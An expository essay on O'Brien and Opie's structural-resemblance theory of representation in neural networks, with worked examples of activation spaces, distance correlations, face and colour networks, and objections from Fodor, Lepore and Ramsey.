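# O'Brien and Opie's theory that neural networks represent by structural resemblance

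## Vehicles, contents and activation spaces

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, philosophers at the University of Adelaide, hold that an artificial neural network represents the world by structural resemblance, meaning that the physical relations among the network's patterns of activity mirror relations among the things it has learned to deal with. No single state inside the network has to resemble what it stands for. O'Brien and Opie set out the theory in papers from 2004 and 2006 as a contribution to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that aims to explain human intellectual abilities using such networks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*).

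The theory competes with a more familiar view that the mind works like a digital computer. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* that a computer's symbols have only an arbitrary or conventional relation to what they stand for, and that its designers write rules that respect the meanings they intend. Nobody assigns meanings to the inner states of a trained network, so if those states mean anything, something other than a designer's decision must give them their meaning.

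Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents, or how it represents things as being. On a street map, the vehicles are ink marks, and two of them may have the content that the church is north of the bridge. In a thermometer, the vehicle is a column of alcohol, which at a certain height has the content that the air is at 18 degrees. A vehicle seldom has the properties it represents. For example, a map can represent a lake without being wet.

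A theory of content has to explain why a given vehicle has the content it has, and not some other content or none. Pointing to the cartographer who drew a map and the reader who consults its legend doesn't fully explain the map's content, because their mental representations also have content, and nobody reads a legend to interpret those. The theory also has to allow for error. A map that puts a church on the wrong bank of a river is still a map of that church, and a jammed thermometer still indicates 18 degrees when the room warms to 25. The theory should also make sense of what representations are for. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who sees a cab coming and steps aside or hails it. The theory should help explain how a cab out in the street can shape a plan made inside the person's head. One popular answer is that the person is in a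 state with the approaching cab as its content.

### From an input to a point

The simplest networks in this literature have three layers of units. The input units receive numbers that encode a stimulus, the output units deliver the result, and the hidden units lie between them. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that measures its strength. A hidden unit multiplies the activity of each input unit by the weight of the connection from it, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, which often squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the activity of hidden unit *j* is

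*h*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ is the activity of input unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight from *i* to *j*, *b*ⱼ the bias and *f* the activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid, *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The output units repeat the procedure on the activities of the hidden units.

Modellers usually set the weights by backpropagation. They start with random weights and a training set of inputs paired with desired outputs. The training program runs an input through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the network may give the right answers, often for inputs outside the training set too. Because the starting weights are random, two networks can learn to do a task equally well with quite different weights.

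Suppose a toy network has two input units, which take the readings of a red-light sensor and a green-light sensor, and two hidden units. The weights from the red and green inputs are 2 and −2 for the first hidden unit, and −1 and 3 for the second. The hidden units have no biases and use the sigmoid activation function. Three coloured patches give the following values.

| Patch | Input | Weighted sums | Hidden activities |
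|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 2 and −1 | (0.88, 0.27) |
| Orange | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.2 and −0.2 | (0.77, 0.45) |
| Green | (0, 1) | −2 and 3 | (0.12, 0.95) |

Each pair of numbers in the last column is an activation pattern, the set of activity levels across a layer of units in response to one input. We can plot these patterns on a graph with the first hidden unit's activity on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Red falls low on the right, orange a little above it and to the left, and green near the top left corner. The graph is an activation space, a mathematical space with one axis per unit, in which every activation pattern is a point. A space for eighty hidden units would have eighty axes and be impossible to draw, but the arithmetic would be the same.

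The distance between the points for red and orange is √((0.88 − 0.77)² + (0.27 − 0.45)²), or 0.21. The distance from orange to green is 0.82, and from red to green it is 1.02. So the network puts red near orange and both far from green, much as a person would. The hand-picked weights guarantee this result here, but in a real network it would be a finding. Philosophers look mostly at the hidden layer because, as Townsend points out, the modeller decides how the input and output layers encode things, while training shapes the hidden layer.

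### Meaning as position

The idea that representation might rest on relations among inner states is older than these networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar various American states are in shape, sometimes from drawn outlines and sometimes from the names alone, and the two sets of judgements agreed well. Shepard and Chipman proposed a second-order isomorphism, which *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* explains as a match between the similarities among shapes and the similarities among their inner representations, rather than between a shape and its own representation. On this view, the brain's representation of a square need only be closer to its representation of a rectangle than to its representation of a star, and need not itself be square.

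In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978), Stephen Palmer, another psychologist, distinguished matches that depend on the nature of the vehicles from matches that somebody imposes on them from outside. For example, lines on paper can stand for people, with longer lines for taller people. If the first line is longer than the second and the second is longer than the third, the first must be longer than the third, just as with heights. Dots can also stand for people, with an arrow from one dot to another meaning "taller than". Someone could draw these arrows in a circle, so they behave like heights only if the person drawing them makes sure that they do.

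Paul Churchland brought this way of thinking to neural networks. Laakso and Cottrell (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, credit a paper of his from 1986 with making him connectionism's ambassador to philosophy. He claimed that position in activation space carries meaning, so that the nearer two activation patterns lie, the more alike their contents are. Treating concepts as places in such a space would help explain why people largely agree in their judgements of similarity, identify a word faster just after a related word, and treat some members of a category as better examples than others.

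In Churchland's early examples, the axes of the activation space fixed a pattern's position. Each hidden unit stood for some feature of the input, and a pattern's content was the combination of features present, each to its own degree. By 1998, after criticism from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, he had given this up and held that a pattern has its content through its distances from the other patterns rather than its values on particular axes.

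Fodor and Lepore named the view "state-space semantics" and attacked it in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If concepts are positions in a space, then two people's concepts of a dog are alike when they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore replied that two people have the same space only if its dimensions are the same, and since positions are supposed to give meanings, the dimensions must be the same in meaning. To know whether two concepts share a meaning, we must therefore first know whether two dimensions do, and this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) they illustrated the problem with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. The other has never heard of Guadalajara, and so lacks the dimension on which the first person's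 concept has a value. The geometry alone doesn't determine how similar their concepts are, because it defines similarity only within one set of dimensions.

One network may have five hidden units and another ten. Even when the numbers match, the third unit in one network need not correspond to the third unit in the other. If contents depended on the axes of activation space, each of which corresponds to a single unit, we could not tell whether two networks that sort the same colours equally well represent them in the same way.

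### Comparing two spaces by their distances

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing two networks by the distances among their activation patterns, without reference to the axes of their activation spaces. They present the same *m* stimuli to both networks, record the hidden pattern that each stimulus produces, and compute the distance between every two patterns within each network. They then correlate the two resulting lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The correlation is 1 when the distances in one network increase exactly linearly with those in the other, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they decrease exactly linearly.

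Suppose four networks each respond to four stimuli, red, orange, green and blue. Network K has two hidden units, with red at (0.1, 0.1), orange at (0.4, 0.1), green at (0.4, 0.5) and blue at (0.1, 0.5), which are the corners of a rectangle. Network L has three hidden units, with red at (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), orange at (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), green at (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and blue at (0.2, 0.9, 0.9). Network M is like K except that blue is at (0.4, 0.9). Network N is like K except that the positions of orange and green are swapped.

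| Pair | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Red–green | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Red–blue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.4 |
| Orange–green | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Orange–blue | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Green–blue | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with K | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −1 |

To calculate the figure for M, we subtract from each distance the average of its column (0.4 for K, 0.542 for M), multiply the two differences for each pair of colours, and add the six products, which gives 0.060. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, which gives 0.060/√(0.040 × 0.265) = 0.58, so misplacing one colour has weakened the match considerably.

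K and L match perfectly, although they have different numbers of units and no colour has the same pattern in both. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement doesn't change the distances, and a uniform change of scale doesn't affect the correlation, so it doesn't matter that L's rectangle is twice the size of K's. N has exactly the same four points as K, and its score of −1 comes entirely from which colour is assigned to which point. As Laakso and Cottrell acknowledge, the method requires the experimenter to know which stimulus produced which pattern.

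Churchland's own measure takes the difference between two corresponding distances, divides it by their sum, averages the results over all pairs and subtracts that average from 1. On the networks above, it gives 0.67 for K and its faithful copy L, but 0.83 for K and N, which has two colours swapped. N therefore scores higher than L unless the shapes are first scaled to the same size. Townsend ran both measures on a range of examples, also found that they can disagree, and preferred the correlation. Churchland himself adopted the correlation in 1998 as the answer to Fodor and Lepore.

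Laakso and Cottrell's measure answers the 1992 objection well. Researchers can apply it without knowing what any unit stands for or pairing the units of one network with those of another, so they don't have to match the dimensions first. Laakso and Cottrell also showed that the measure finds real agreement between colour networks that they had trained with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. Neuroscientists later met the same obstacle when they tried to pair the units of a computer model with the channels of a brain recording, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a closely related technique to avoid it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from this technique, so two systems that score highly because their distances are similar may still work in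 different ways.

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that the axes of an activation space correspond to neurons, whereas they had asked about dimensions of meaning. They argued that a way of matching brain states across brains of different sizes is not yet a way of matching contents. In their supporting thought experiment, two people place rocks on the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and agree on all three, but the second person also has a dimension of animacy and takes rocks to be livelier than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock are surely different.

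The example counts against Churchland's idea of fitting a smaller space inside a larger one. It is a weaker objection to correlating distances, because a high value for animacy would move rocks away from turtles and towards dogs, which would change the list of distances. The general complaint is harder to answer. Laakso and Cottrell started from Churchland's premise that proximity in activation space captures content, and inferred that networks with the same distances represent the same things. Their method gives a way to apply that premise but cannot show that it is true.

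It also does not connect either network with the world. If red and green swap places in K, and orange and blue swap at the same time, all six distances stay the same and the correlation with the original K is still 1, so the shape alone does not determine which corner is red. Churchland thought that two such shapes would in general fit together in only one way, and he is probably right about lopsided shapes with many corners. But a unique fit would only pair the points of one network with the points of the other, without determining what either set represents. Two networks trained on the same faulty data might match each other perfectly and both get the colours wrong. Detecting the error would require comparing the distances in a network with the relations among the colours themselves, and O'Brien and Opie locate content in a match between these distances and relations.

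## O'Brien and Opie's theory of content by structural resemblance

O'Brien and Opie came to this theory of content through a theory of consciousness. In *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999), they distinguished two ways of explaining consciousness. A process theory explains it by what the brain does with its representations, such as making them available to many other systems at once. A vehicle theory explains it by the kind of physical state that carries those representations. O'Brien and Opie defended a vehicle theory on which every conscious experience is a stable activation pattern, in which neurons briefly hold their firing rates steady. On this theory, what a person knows but isn't thinking about is unconscious because it exists only in the strengths of the brain's connections.

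The journal printed the article with replies from other researchers, some of whom worried about its reliance on representation. An activation pattern is a representation only if it has content, and most philosophers thought that content depends on what causes a state or on what the system does with it. If they were right, two identical activation patterns in different surroundings could have different contents. O'Brien and Opie identified the experience with the pattern alone, so they would have had to accept that two people could have the same experience while representing different things. This is less of a problem if content depends largely on the patterns themselves. In their answer to the commentators, *Putting Content into a Vehicle Theory of Consciousness*, O'Brien and Opie turned to second-order resemblance.

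In the same year O'Brien argued in *Acta Analytica* that connectionists are committed to a resemblance theory anyway, because the nature of a neural network's vehicles is so hard to separate from the course of its processing. In *Connectionist Vehicles, Structural Resemblance, and the Phenomenal Mind* (2001), O'Brien and Opie applied the idea to consciousness, assuming that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie 2004) then supplied the definitions. *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (O'Brien and Opie 2005, in print 2006) applied them to a colour network and extended the theory to connection weights. In *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015), O'Brien argued for resemblance from the causes of behaviour, without relying on the theory of consciousness. A reader can therefore reject the claim that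 experiences are activation patterns and still accept the theory of content.

Marc Artiga lists the 2004 chapter among several works that treat exploiting a structural match as a mark of clear cases of representation. He also cites it as an attempt to explain why a representation has the particular content it has, which is the aim at issue here.

### Kinds of resemblance

Two things can resemble each other by sharing a property such as colour, mass or electric charge. O'Brien and Opie call this first-order resemblance. A bronze bust shares its shape with somebody's head, and a paint sample shares its colour with a wall. In second-order resemblance, the relations among the vehicles match the relations among the things they represent, and the vehicles need not share any property with those things.

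O'Brien and Opie give the example of a mercury thermometer. If the column is 50 millimetres long at 10 degrees, 60 at 20 and 70 at 30, the order of the lengths matches the order of the temperatures, and equal steps in length match equal steps in temperature. The thermometer represents temperature through these matching relations, not through the mercury being at the same temperature as the air. A lump of iron left in the room also takes on the temperature of the air, but nobody can read the temperature off it.

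Townsend reports that the 2004 chapter adds the example of a weather map. An isobar is a line through places with the same air pressure. If neighbouring isobars always differ by 4 hectopascals, the pressure changes twice as steeply where the lines are 1 centimetre apart as where they are 2 centimetres apart. Distances on a street map match distances on the ground, whereas distances between isobars on the weather map match the steepness of a change in pressure, which isn't a distance.

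The chapter also defines second-order resemblance in the language of sets. Let *V* be a set of vehicles and *R* a set of relations among them, and let *O* be a set of represented objects and *Q* a set of relations among those. The relations may be spatial, causal, structural or inferential. The two systems resemble each other at second order if we can pair at least some members of *V* one-to-one with members of *O*, and at least some members of *R* one-to-one with members of *Q*, so that the pairing preserves the relations. If *f* pairs the objects and *g* pairs the relations, then for every relation *r* and all vehicles *a* and *b* in the pairing,

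if *r*(*a*, *b*), then *g*(*r*)(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

Suppose a church, a mill, a bridge and an inn lie in that order from north to south, and a villager draws a map with a mark for each. The only relation in *R* is "higher on the page than", which corresponds to "further north than" in *Q*. The villager puts the first three marks in the right order but draws the inn at the top by mistake. The map still resembles the village at second order, because the definition requires a match only for some of the objects, and the first three marks match.

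Once the villager has moved the inn to its proper place on the map, every mark corresponds to a building, and the pairing preserves every relation in *R*. This stronger match is a homomorphism. This holds even if the village also has a school and forty houses that the map doesn't mark. An isomorphism would also require a mark for every building, and the two systems would then have exactly the same relational organisation.

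O'Brien and Opie consider isomorphism too strict for a theory of representation. The sketch map supports their view, since hardly any map shows everything in the area it covers. The weak definition allows for such omissions and for errors like the misplaced inn. But it sets no minimum number of objects or relations, so it is very easy to satisfy. This leaves it open to the objection that resemblance is too common to determine content.

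The definition allows any kind of relation among the vehicles. O'Brien and Opie therefore distinguish structural resemblance, in which physical relations among the vehicles match relations among the things represented, from functional resemblance, in which causal relations do. The lengths of a mercury column resemble temperatures structurally. The codes in a pocket calculator resemble numbers functionally. The voltages that stand for 8 need not be greater than those that stand for 3 or 5, but the circuits ensure that the codes for 3 and 5, together with an instruction to add, produce the code for 8. The pattern of causes and effects among the codes therefore matches the pattern of sums among the numbers. O'Brien equates structural resemblance with what Palmer called natural isomorphism, in which the match depends on the nature of the vehicles.

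The theory bases content on structural resemblance rather than functional resemblance. A functional resemblance consists in what the vehicles cause, so using it to explain what they cause would be circular. By contrast, the length of a mercury column varies with temperature whether or not anything responds to it, which is why a device can use the length to respond to the temperature.

### From behaviour to resemblance

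O'Brien's 2015 argument begins with a puzzle about how content can affect behaviour. Suppose a woman runs for a bus because she believes it is about to leave. The signals that move her legs depend only on the state of her brain at the time. Yet many philosophers think her brain state is a belief about the bus partly because of relations between her brain and the world, such as a history of dealings with buses. If these relations give the belief its content but make no difference to the signals, the content seems to have no effect on her behaviour.

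Some philosophers have tried to solve this puzzle by defining a "narrow" content that depends on the brain alone, for example the role a state plays among other inner states. Critics have replied that someone who thinks of an apple is thinking of a fruit, not a role. O'Brien agrees that content must relate the thinker to the world, and blames the puzzle on a poor understanding of this relation. Most philosophers treat representation as a relation between two things, a vehicle and an object, and say only that the vehicle is "about" the object.

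O'Brien adds a third element, the interpretation, following the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the philosopher of cognitive science Barbara von Eckardt. For a public representation such as a map, the interpretation is a thought about the mapped area that the map produces in a reader. A map in a locked drawer has the capacity to produce such thoughts, but on O'Brien's view it doesn't represent anything by itself.

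Mental representations need a different kind of interpretation. If one thought represented only by producing another, the second would need a third, and so on. A theory that aims to explain representation in physical terms also can't take any representations for granted. O'Brien observes that thoughts about an object change how a person is disposed to behave towards it, which is why maps are useful. He therefore takes the interpretation of a mental vehicle to be its effect on the system's behavioural dispositions towards the represented object. Content relates a creature to the world by enabling it to respond selectively to particular things.

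On any theory of content, the relation between vehicle and object that gives the vehicle its content must also explain how the system comes to respond selectively to that object. Philosophers have mostly considered two candidates for this relation, causation and resemblance. On a causal theory, a vehicle represents the things that cause it, or would cause it in suitable conditions.

O'Brien tests causal theories using the version proposed by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who accepted much the same condition. On Dretske's theory, an inner state must first vary reliably with something in the world. It comes to represent that thing when evolution, learning or a designer gives it a job in controlling behaviour because of what it indicates. His example is a thermostat whose two-metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and lights the furnace.

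O'Brien points out that the room's temperature causes changes in the strip, and that the strip's curvature also corresponds in an orderly way to the temperature. If the curvature corresponded to the temperature without being caused by it, the thermostat would still run the furnace properly. If the temperature warmed the strip without bending it, the furnace would never come on. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence explains how the thermostat can control the furnace, while the causal relation only brings the correspondence about. He makes the same objection to causal theories in general. The fact that something outside causes an inner state doesn't by itself explain how the state can guide behaviour, because that depends on the state's own properties and on the rest of the system.

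An orderly correspondence between curvatures and temperatures is a resemblance. A brain could have a second-order resemblance to what it represents, since two systems can share a pattern of relations while having quite different physical properties. First-order resemblance, which requires shared physical properties, isn't a serious candidate, because people can think of red spheres without having anything red and spherical in their heads. Second-order resemblance also meets O'Brien's condition. If a device contains states related to one another as the outside temperatures are, those states work as a stand-in for the temperatures, and the device's makers need only connect the furnace to them.

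### How far the thermostat counts against causal theories

O'Brien's example of a strip that warms without bending doesn't prove as much as he claims. Such a strip lacks the causal connection that matters to Dretske, between the air's temperature and the strip's shape. The air's temperature still affects the strip's temperature, but no other part of the thermostat responds to that. A causal theorist can say that the thermostat fails because the right causal connection is missing, and that restoring this connection restores control of the furnace.

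The disagreement is partly about labels. Dretske allowed that a state may indicate a condition without being its effect, as long as the two are correlated by more than coincidence. O'Brien replies that this makes Dretske's theory almost a resemblance theory, and that it is a causal theory only if indication means causation. But a theorist who thinks that causes normally produce the useful correspondences may not care what the theory is called.

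O'Brien's example of magnetic bacteria separates the two relations better. Some bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which steer them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this takes them down into deeper water, where there is less oxygen. As the philosopher Ruth Millikan noted, the lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnets to point that way. The two directions merely coincide, and O'Brien infers that evolution can make use of a correspondence with no causal link behind it. He is right about what keeps the bacteria alive, but whether the case refutes a causal theory of content depends on what the magnets represent. A causal theorist can answer that they represent magnetic north, which does cause their alignment.

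Not all thermostats work by structural resemblance. In a digital thermostat, each temperature produces a string of ones and zeros. The manufacturer could assign the strings to temperatures in any order, as long as a chip stored a table of the strings that should turn on the furnace. This thermostat would respond to temperature just as selectively as one with a bending strip. So structural resemblance explains selective behaviour in some devices but isn't necessary for it. To show that it explains behaviour in brains, O'Brien and Opie also need to claim that brains are more like the thermostat with a bending strip than the digital one.

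Resemblance also doesn't pick out a particular thing, as a causal chain does. If the house next door happens to warm and cool at the same times, the bends of the strip correspond to the temperatures there just as well. O'Brien says that the thermostat's dispositions determine which house's air the strip represents, because the thermostat acts on the air in its own house. But it does so through wires, a furnace and moving air, which are causal connections. Causal relations therefore seem to help determine which air the strip represents, even if resemblance determines which temperature each bend represents that air as having.

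The account of interpretation is also harder to apply to objects that nobody can act on, such as prime numbers and unicorns. A person can be disposed to draw unicorns or talk about them, but this behaviour is directed at paper and listeners rather than at unicorns. O'Brien grants that the thermostat is a very simple case and that it is an open question whether the solution extends to human thought.

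### Analog computation

The claim that brains work more like the strip than like the chip is part of O'Brien and Opie's account of computation. They wanted a definition that covers more than digital computers but doesn't cover everything. Some philosophers say a physical system computes when its states correspond to the steps of some function or algorithm. O'Brien and Opie object that, on this definition, intestines and cups of tea also compute, since every system that obeys physical laws follows some function. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that digestion implements computations, but says these computations aren't what makes it digestion, whereas a system thinks because of the computations it implements. O'Brien and Opie find this unhelpful, because cognitive scientists adopted the concept of computation to explain what sets intelligent systems apart.

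O'Brien and Opie define a computation as a causal process that involves representations and whose course depends on their content. Content can influence such a process in two ways. One is found in digital computers, which respond only to the form of their symbols, so content has its influence through the rules the designers choose. Chalmers objects that Alan Turing originally defined a computing machine without mentioning meaning. O'Brien and Opie reply that meaning enters when designers select rules that lead from true statements to other true statements.

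In an analog computer, the representational vehicles have a structure like that of the things they represent, and this structure drives the process. O'Brien and Opie's example is a graph of velocity against time. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from rest to 20 metres per second over 10 seconds. Its graph is a straight line, and the triangle below the line has an area of ½ × 10 × 20 = 100, so the car has travelled 100 metres. The slope is 2, so the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. Measuring the graph gives facts about the car because lengths on the paper stand in the same relations as the car's times and velocities.

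On O'Brien and Opie's view, neural networks are analog computers in this sense, and the physical relations among activation patterns correspond to the lengths on the graph. Other philosophers have also linked structural and analog representation. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* identifies the two in its title, and Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, gives an example from the brain. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that lie near one another represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. This example concerns the locations of neurons. In O'Brien and Opie's networks, the same units produce every activation pattern, and the relevant relations are differences between patterns.

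### A network that recognises faces

The 2004 chapter's main example is a network that Garrison Cottrell and a colleague described in 1990 and that Churchland later made familiar to philosophers. As Townsend describes it, the network has 4,096 input units, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 64-by-64-pixel photograph. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to eight output units. Five of the output units give a code that serves as the person's name, two indicate male and female, and one indicates whether the picture shows a face.

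The modellers trained the network on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without faces. It learned to classify all of these correctly, and it identified the same 11 people in 98% of new photographs. On pictures of unfamiliar people and scenes, it distinguished faces from other things every time and got the person's sex right about 80% of the time.

The hidden layer's activation space has one region for faces and another for everything else. The face region divides into male and female parts, each containing smaller regions for individual people. A point halfway between the average male and average female patterns corresponds to a face of ambiguous sex. Churchland also showed which images excite single hidden units most strongly. These resemble whole faces rather than noses or mouths, so it would be hard to find the network's contents by assigning a facial feature to each unit.

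O'Brien and Opie treat this arrangement as a case of structural resemblance. Photographs of one person resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of anyone else, and they produce activation patterns that lie close together. The distances between the patterns for different people also correspond to how much those people look alike. O'Brien and Opie suggest that this structural resemblance may give the network its ability to recognise faces.

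The training procedure makes the arrangement more impressive in one respect, because the labels can't have imposed it. The modellers first trained the network without labels, to reproduce each photograph from the activity of its hidden units. They then added the eight output units and trained the connections to them from the hidden layer. Townsend at one point attributes the division between the sexes to explicit training, but by his own description the hidden layer had taken shape before anyone supplied a label. However, the network had learned to compress photographs, which can be alike in their lighting or camera angle as well as in the faces they show, so its distances may reflect similarities among the pictures more than among the people.

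Townsend trained new networks on two collections of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15, labelled only with names. For each collection, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 networks with 5 to 25. The networks identified the people in 91% to 99% of the photographs he had kept for testing. Townsend then computed the average pattern for each person in each network, and used Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare the distances between these averages across networks. In the networks with 80 hidden units, the average correlation was 0.81 for one collection and 0.82 for the other. In the smaller networks, it was 0.07 for both.

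The small networks are a problem for the suggestion that recognition depends on a resemblance to the domain of faces. If the distances in all of them matched the real similarities among the people, the distances would also match from one network to another, but they hardly do. Yet the small networks recognise people well, which apparently requires only that each person's patterns stay separate from everyone else's. The larger networks develop a common arrangement, but it may not correspond to how people see faces. Townsend looked at the two people whom one large network placed closest together and the two it placed furthest apart, and he couldn't say whether human observers would find the first pair more alike.

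### A network that sorts colours

O'Brien and Opie's second example is a network that Laakso and Cottrell designed to sort colours. Its inputs are reflectance spectra, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Laakso and Cottrell used 523 spectra from a database at the University of Kuopio in Finland, measured from the colour cards in a standard atlas, the *Munsell Book of Color*. Each spectrum runs from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5, which gives 61 numbers, one for each of the network's input units. The network also has three hidden units and five output units, one each for red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

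O'Brien and Opie trained a series of these networks by backpropagation and reproduced the original network's accuracy of more than 90%. Each network has only three hidden units, so a three-dimensional plot can show the whole activation space. In each network, the points for different colours occupied separate regions, which planes could divide from each other.

Most connectionists agree that this separation enables the network to give the right answers. O'Brien and Opie add that the patterns as a group structurally resemble aspects of the task domain. They say that physical similarities and differences among the hidden patterns correspond to similarities and differences among the reflectance spectra. A pattern therefore gets its content from its place in a system of patterns that matches a system of spectra.

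Laakso and Cottrell's own measurements cast doubt on this description. Townsend reports that, in colour networks with three hidden units, they found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances among input patterns and the distances among hidden patterns. If the hidden layer simply preserved the relations among spectra, the correlation would be high. O'Brien and Opie can reply that their definition requires only some relations to match, and that similarity between colours isn't the same as similarity between spectra. For instance, a pale red card reflects much more light than a dark red one at almost every wavelength, so their spectra are far apart, but both cards are red. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the hidden patterns have to resemble colours rather than spectra. Testing this would require comparing the distances among hidden patterns with the relations among colours,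 because the separation of the regions doesn't show whether the two match.

### What the distances stand for

Structural resemblance requires physical relations among the vehicles, but an activation space is a mathematical device. O'Brien and Opie answer that when a brain realises the network, each point in the space stands for a physical pattern of neural firing, so the distance between two points corresponds to a physical relation between two patterns.

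The toy network with two hidden units shows what they mean. Its patterns for red (0.88, 0.27) and orange (0.77, 0.45) are 0.21 apart. Suppose the two units are neurons with a maximum rate of 100 spikes per second. They fire at 88 and 27 for red, and at 77 and 45 for orange. From red to orange, one neuron slows by 11 spikes per second and the other speeds up by 18, and √(11² + 18²) is about 21, or 0.21 of the maximum rate. The distance on the graph summarises two differences in firing rate that an experimenter could measure with electrodes. The same may not be true of a network that exists only as a simulation on a digital computer.

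These physical relations hold between patterns that occur at different times. When the network responds to a red card, its hidden layer has only the pattern for red. Similarly, a thermometer's column has only one length at a time. O'Brien and Opie accept that the hidden patterns can influence later stages of processing, but they point out that the patterns are products of the step from input to hidden layer and can't explain how that step works. The only structure present throughout is the set of connection weights, which produces all the patterns. If content is to shape this step, as their definition of computation requires, the weights must represent something too.

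## Connection weights as representations

O'Brien and Opie wanted to dispel doubts about whether connectionist networks compute at all. The content of the hidden patterns could not settle these doubts, because it can't guide the step that produces the patterns, and most of the computation happens in that step. As O'Brien and Opie point out, turning regions of activation space into colour labels is fairly simple. Getting from 61 reflectance values to separate regions is harder, and the weights between the input and hidden layers do this for every card.

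If only activation patterns have content, a network seems to do no more than associate ideas, with nothing meaningful between one pattern and the next. Fodor and other critics had long dismissed connectionism as a modern version of associationism, the old doctrine that thinking consists of one idea triggering another. Connectionists usually reply that the weights hold the network's long-term knowledge, while activation patterns carry information that lasts only until the next input. O'Brien and Opie accept this reply but think it needs an account of how weights get their content, comparable to the one for activation patterns.

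### Ramsey's challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey doubted that anyone could supply such an account. In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997), he argued that explanations of cognition would lose nothing if theorists stopped treating weights and hidden units as representations.

Ramsey compared weights with the rules in a conventional computer program. A program for sorting colours might contain the line "if the surface reflects mostly long wavelengths, print *red*". A programmer can find that line, see when the computer uses it, and delete it without touching the line for green, so it is natural to say that the line encodes a command. In a trained network, Ramsey held, "all the system's know-how is superimposed on all the weights". He allowed that some weights matter more on some occasions than others, but held that no weight encodes a particular command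 or governs a particular step.

In the toy network for red, orange and green patches, the first hidden unit had a weight of 2 from the red-light sensor. If we lower this weight to 1, the unit's activity falls from 0.88 to 0.73 for red and from 0.77 to 0.60 for orange. We can't adjust the unit's response to red without also changing its response to orange. Ramsey concluded that theorists should describe networks as dynamical systems, using equations for how their states change over time, without mentioning what the states represent.

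His inference from single weights to the weights as a whole is open to question. A printed sentence can state a command even though none of its letters does. A network's know-how might likewise belong to groups of weights rather than to single weights, even if the groups overlap.

Recent work on language models supports this possibility. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple matrices that add up to the originals. Each part spreads over many weights, and many parts share the same weights. The researchers optimised the division so that only a small fraction of the parts would be needed on any one input. They also required that removing the other parts preserve the model's output, even when an adversarial procedure chose which ones to remove.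 They used what they had learned about individual parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

So know-how can overlap in the weights and still divide into parts with different jobs, at least in this model. This weakens Ramsey's contrast with computer programs but doesn't refute his conclusion, because Bushnaq and colleagues describe the parts as mechanisms, and mechanisms can do different jobs without representing anything, as the parts of a gearbox do.

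### From weight matrices to fan-ins

O'Brien and Opie first looked for a direct relation between weights and task. They trained 20 networks, each starting from different random weights, on Laakso and Cottrell's colour task until each was close to 100% accurate. They then correlated the input-to-hidden weight matrices of all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were scattered around an average of zero. Since the networks' weights had no simple relation to each other, O'Brien and Opie thought it unlikely that each set had a simple relation to colours.

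This comparison is strict because it pairs hidden units by their position in the list. Suppose one network has two hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same two units in the opposite order. If their connections to the output layer are swapped too, the networks respond identically to every input, yet the correlation between their weight lists, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), is −1. The result therefore doesn't rule out similar units in different positions.

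O'Brien and Opie next proposed that smaller groups of weights, called fan-ins, structurally resemble aspects of the task domain in a successful network. A fan-in is the list of weights on the connections leading into one hidden unit, which is one row of the weight matrix. In the colour network, each fan-in has 61 weights, one for each wavelength measured, so we can plot it as a curve on the same horizontal axis as a spectrum.

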